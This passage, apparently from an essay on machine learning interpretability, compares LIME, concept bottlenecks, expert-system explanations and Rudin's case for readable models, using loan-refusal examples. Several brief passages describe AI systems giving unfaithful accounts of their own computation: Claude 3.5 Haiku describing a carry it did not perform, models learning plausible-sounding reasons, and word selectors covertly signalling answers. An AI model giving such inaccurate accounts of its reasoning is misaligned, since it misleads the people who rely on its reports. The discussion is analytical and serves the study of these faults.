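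Averaging can lose the most important information. Suppose that having an extra bank account lowers the network's risk score by 0.02 for each of 900 homeowners and raises it by 0.18 for each of 100 tenants. The average effect is (−18 + 18)/1,000 = 0, so extra accounts seem irrelevant. If the engineer ignores the signs and averages the sizes, she gets (18 + 18)/1,000 = 0.036. This shows that extra accounts matter, but not in which direction, and 0.036 is not the size of the effect for any applicant. She can't tell from either average that an extra account could easily get a tenant refused.

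The engineer can recover the pattern by keeping the individual values and separating homeowners from tenants, but she has to think of housing first. Picking examples wouldn't necessarily help, because a rule like SP-LIME's, which counts each feature only once, could show her a homeowner with an extra account and then treat extra accounts as covered.

Local accounts also hold only near their own inputs, so even a thousand of them may not cover the next applicant. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map. Broniatowski warns that LIME can give analysts false confidence about cases unlike the one it describes, and compares this to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA's engineers had used a model outside its valid range and concluded that the foam that struck the shuttle's wing was not a threat.

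A concept bottleneck avoids this problem only in its last step, which is the same for every applicant.

### Do the three claims hold together?

The working distinction combines claims about where an account comes from, how it arises and whom it serves. The claim about whom it serves does not hold for either outside tools or learned accounts. Outside tools can serve consumers, as the counterfactual letter and Barbella's tool do. MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026) describes another, an interface that lets everyday users look inside a chatbot's neural network before the chatbot has written anything. Learned accounts can also serve designers. Researchers use verbalizers to look for hidden motives, and the concepts in CW-Net, which MIT News presents as helping drivers, also helped the researchers find a fault in the planner.

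Neither outside analysis nor a model's own explanation is guaranteed to be faithful to the model's computation. LIME can rank features differently when run twice on the same prediction. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers included carrying a 1, but researchers found no sign of carrying in its computation.

The distinction is still useful because an account's origin affects how it is likely to go wrong. Outside tools mostly go wrong because they approximate. LIME may use too few altered copies or a badly chosen neighbourhood, and t-SNE can't show how far apart two groups really are. An engineer can change the settings or use another tool without changing the model.

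An explanation that a model learns to give can be wrong because of what training rewarded. A language model may have learned to give reasons that sound good to people, a word selector may have learned to signal the answer through its choice of words, and a concept value may also carry information about the applicant's postcode. These faults are in the weights, so running the model again doesn't remove them. The designer has to test for them from outside or train the model differently.

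An explanation that comes from outside the model is also more independent evidence. If a language model repeats its reason for refusing an application, the repetition adds little, because both answers come from the same network and may share the same error. Changing the application and rerunning it, or tracing features as researchers did for 36 + 59, is a better check. A developer can still build a model that misleads outside tools, but an auditor can at least choose which tool to use.

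A designer can apply LIME to a finished model, but has to plan for a concept bottleneck before training or rebuild the model around one later.

### An earlier version in expert systems

In expert systems, programs that solve problems with rules written by people, explanations came from inside the system but mainly suited its designers. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, describes how MYCIN answered two questions, "why" and "how", from a trace of its own execution. The trace records what the program did, so there is good reason to think the explanation is faithful. But Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, found that such explanations were far more appropriate for the engineers who maintained a system than for its end users. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, agree that the early reasoning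 traces were best suited to debugging.

The XPLAIN system tried to improve on this by recording the designer's justification for each rule. Wick calls its explanations excellent, but again best suited to the engineer.

Wick and Thompson therefore separated the line of reasoning, which the program follows to its answer, from the line of explanation, which a second process builds for the user. This second process takes some elements of the reasoning, reorganises them and adds knowledge of the subject. Suppose a lending program refuses an applicant after applying 40 rules, many of them about the order in which to check her records. The second process might pick out her debts and late payment, and add from a lending manual that the two together often precede a default, even though this is not in any of the program's rules.

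Wick goes further and suggests that if the program's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explanation could present an easier one instead, deliberately giving up faithfulness. Wick defends this by comparison with human experts, who don't remember every step of their reasoning and fill the gaps from other sources, such as textbooks. The same description fits how Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition some thirty years later.

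Whether a reconstructed account is good enough depends on what its reader has to do. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, built a tool that reconstructs explanations without relying on the program's reasoning trace. A machinist mainly needs to know whether a plan will work, and can judge the reasons from experience with lathes. Rosenfeld and Richardson call such an account a justification: it gives a reason to accept a decision, but need not have any connection with how the system reached it. An applicant who has been refused credit needs more than a justification, because the law entitles her to the factors the lender actually used.

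Wick also saw a use for reconstruction inside the system. People who explain a problem to a colleague often notice something they had missed, and a program that tries to justify a rule it has learned might likewise find exceptions to it. Researchers had argued heatedly at workshops in 1988 and 1990 about whether explanation should be a main task of an expert system. By 1993, most participants at a similar workshop thought it should.

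### Rival definitions

Researchers still don't agree on what "explanation" and "interpretation" mean. In *XAI Handbook*, Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021) collected definitions of both terms from a dozen works and complained that many definitions in the field are circular. The choice of definition matters because different definitions classify the same method differently.

#### Readable models and added accounts

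Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc accounts, which concern what else people can learn from the model. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in a reasonable time. The bank's formula using debt, late payments and income passes this test, but its network with 12,100 weights fails.

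Lipton groups LIME and t-SNE with networks trained to write reasons, calling them all post-hoc, even though the working distinction counts those networks as explanation. This grouping makes sense for the self-driving car whose reasons came from a second network, since that network had no more influence on the driving than LIME would have. It works less well for a concept bottleneck, where a person can follow the last step but not the first, and Lipton accepts that the division isn't absolute.

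Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a similar distinction but uses the words differently. In the definitions Broniatowski quotes from her, an interpretable model has a constrained form that makes it useful to someone or fits what people know about the subject, while an explainable model needs a second model to account for it afterwards. LIME is therefore a clear case of explanation for Rudin, but it counts as interpretation under the working distinction. t-SNE is harder to place, because *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, includes reducing the dimensions of data for visualisation among its ten challenges, but a map made afterwards doesn't make a network readable.

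#### What the reader gets

Broniatowski, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies accounts by what they give the reader. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. If a model rejects an applicant for a flat, the explanation lists the model's weights and shows that the applicant's total fell below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and should build one.

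On this view, the counterfactual letter is an interpretation and a printout of the weights is an explanation, regardless of what produced them. LIME provides neither because, as Broniatowski points out, it describes a simpler model whose outputs only correlate with the original's, and its users still have to explain or interpret the result themselves. This fits the experiments with data scientists, many of whom came up with plausible stories for charts that should have alarmed them.

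Zhong separates an analyst's reading of the evidence from the account given to a recipient, and asks what evidence supports each claim. A rule the model uses is direct evidence of how it works, but an identical rule fitted to the model's outputs is only the result of an additional analysis. An engineer who converts a finished network into one that uses concepts can read the concepts directly, but she is then reading the new model, not the original. A reason written by a language model is only a candidate claim until other evidence supports it.

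This scheme is the most useful of them for deciding what to believe, because it requires a source for every claim and leaves gaps visible. But it has barely been tested. Zhong sorted the example methods alone, so it isn't clear that other people would sort them the same way.

#### Interpretation as something done to an explanation

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that neural networks are already explainable, however large they are. One standard form of scientific explanation is a valid deduction from general laws and particular facts. The bank's network fits this form, because the weights, the rules for combining them and the applicant's data together entail her score. A more complex network adds premises to the deduction, which makes it harder to understand but no less valid, so the network remains just as explainable.

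For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. It can be total or partial, global or local, and approximative or isomorphic (keeping the structure of the original). LIME's surrogate would be a local, approximative interpretation. The European ruling fits this scheme well, since the judges rejected the bare formula because the customer could not understand it, not because it failed to determine her score.

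Erasmus and colleagues also require an explanation to be true. By that standard, the story about carrying the 1 would not count as an explanation of what Claude 3.5 Haiku did, even an unfaithful one. This is stricter than ordinary usage, and it makes the word "explanation" awkward for research on self-explanations, where nobody knows in advance which are true.

Palacio and colleagues also treat interpretation as something people do to an explanation, but for them it means assigning a meaning. An explanation describes facts about the model, such as which pixels have high SHAP values. The interpretation is that these pixels show a chicken's beak and that the model used it to recognise the chicken. On a t-SNE map of Breakout, the positions of the dots describe the activations, and "digging a tunnel" is a meaning the researchers gave to one group of dots. Separating the two steps is helpful because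 a misleading map can still have sensible labels, and the features in an accurate list can be misnamed.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin objects to more than the vocabulary. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining such models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. With the reasons she has given since, the argument runs roughly as follows:

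1. In high-stakes decisions, such as those about loans, medical treatment or prison, a wrong account of a model can do serious harm.
2. An account that someone adds to a black box is either always right, in which case the model is no longer a black box, or sometimes wrong, in which case people can't trust it.
3. For many of these decisions, a model that people can read directly predicts as well as a black box.
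4. Organisations should therefore use readable models for these decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

*Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) gives the second premise in this form, quoting the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's summary of Rudin. The premise is too strong as stated. LIME is sometimes wrong, but it drew attention to the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, and Ribeiro and colleagues could then confirm the problem on other data. An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still raise useful suspicions for someone who can check them. A refused applicant usually can't, so the premise is much more convincing when applied to consumers than to designers.

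#### Can a simple model be as accurate?

The third premise is an empirical claim, and Rudin defends it in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), an August interview. Her interest began with a project to maintain New York City's power grid, which had barely understandable repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Her black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the power engineers could read them and point out mistakes in the models and the data, and the simple models became much more accurate than the black boxes. Part of the gain must have come from the corrections, but the engineers could make them only because they understood the models.

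Rudin also has a mathematical argument for simple models. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no application form records, such as a later illness. This noise makes it hard to tell simple and complex models apart. Suppose a simple model is right about 80% of 1,000 test loans and a complex one about 81%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points (√(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.013), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Rudin and her collaborators have proved the stronger result that, under very general conditions, noise allows simple models to perform as well as complex ones.

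Rudin calls all the models that fit a dataset about equally well its Rashomon set, a name that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman and a Japanese film. A large set often contains a simple model, and perhaps one that also meets a fairness requirement. A model can therefore be accurate without being complex, as INFORMS (2026) notes in a report on one of her talks.

The Rashomon set also limits what a global account of one model can show. A variable that matters a lot in the bank's network may not matter in another network that predicts equally well. Rudin's group therefore looks for variables that are important in every good model, in some of them or in none. The bank can learn more about lending in general this way, but this can't replace an account of the model used to refuse a particular applicant.

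#### The main replies

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable models aren't good enough for many tasks, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This objection is strong where a readable model does worse, but Rudin's third premise covers only cases where it does as well, and her best evidence concerns tables of noisy records, such as loan applications. In the interview she accepts black boxes for advertising, and for outlining organs in medical images when a person can correct the result. She also says that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models, so her argument doesn't show a bank that already uses one how to make it readable.

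Others doubt that "readable" models are as easy to read as the name suggests. *No silver bullet* objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and argues that even decision trees need explaining. A small tree shows how this can happen:

- If income is low and debt is high, refuse.
- If income is low and debt is not high, refuse only if there are late payments.
- If income is not low, refuse only if there are late payments.

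The decision tree checks three conditions before refusing an applicant with a low income, modest debts and late payments. But it refuses everyone with late payments, whatever their income or debts. A letter that repeated her path through the tree would list low income as a reason, although a higher income would not have helped her. Identifying the late payments as the deciding reason takes further analysis, even though every step of the tree is visible.

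Lipton adds that simple models often need heavily processed inputs to match a deep network. The formula may then be short, but people can no longer make much sense of its inputs. A hospital that insists on a transparent model to win doctors' trust may also give up accuracy that would have helped its patients.

Broniatowski argues that people who know data science can follow a linear formula or a list of rules, but others may not, and they can't learn from the formula what to do. When a readable model predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma, people needed medical knowledge to see why. The example also supports Rudin, since the model's readability let the doctors notice the problem.

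Rudin says in the interview that interpretable models are also harder to sell, and that companies will use black boxes to hide proprietary technology. Guillaud quotes Kayser-Bril saying more bluntly that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. This doesn't count against the argument for interpretable models, but it suggests that companies won't act on it unless someone forces them to. Kayser-Bril suggests that lawmakers could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. A regulator would then need a way to establish equal performance, and the lender would have little reason to search hard for the simple model.

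Even a lender that follows Rudin's advice has to decide what to tell people. The bank's formula with debt, late payments and income is short enough to check by hand, yet the reasons for one refusal still depended on whom the bank chose to compare the applicant with. Zhong observes that people can see a model's whole structure and still lack an answer to why one outcome occurred and not another.
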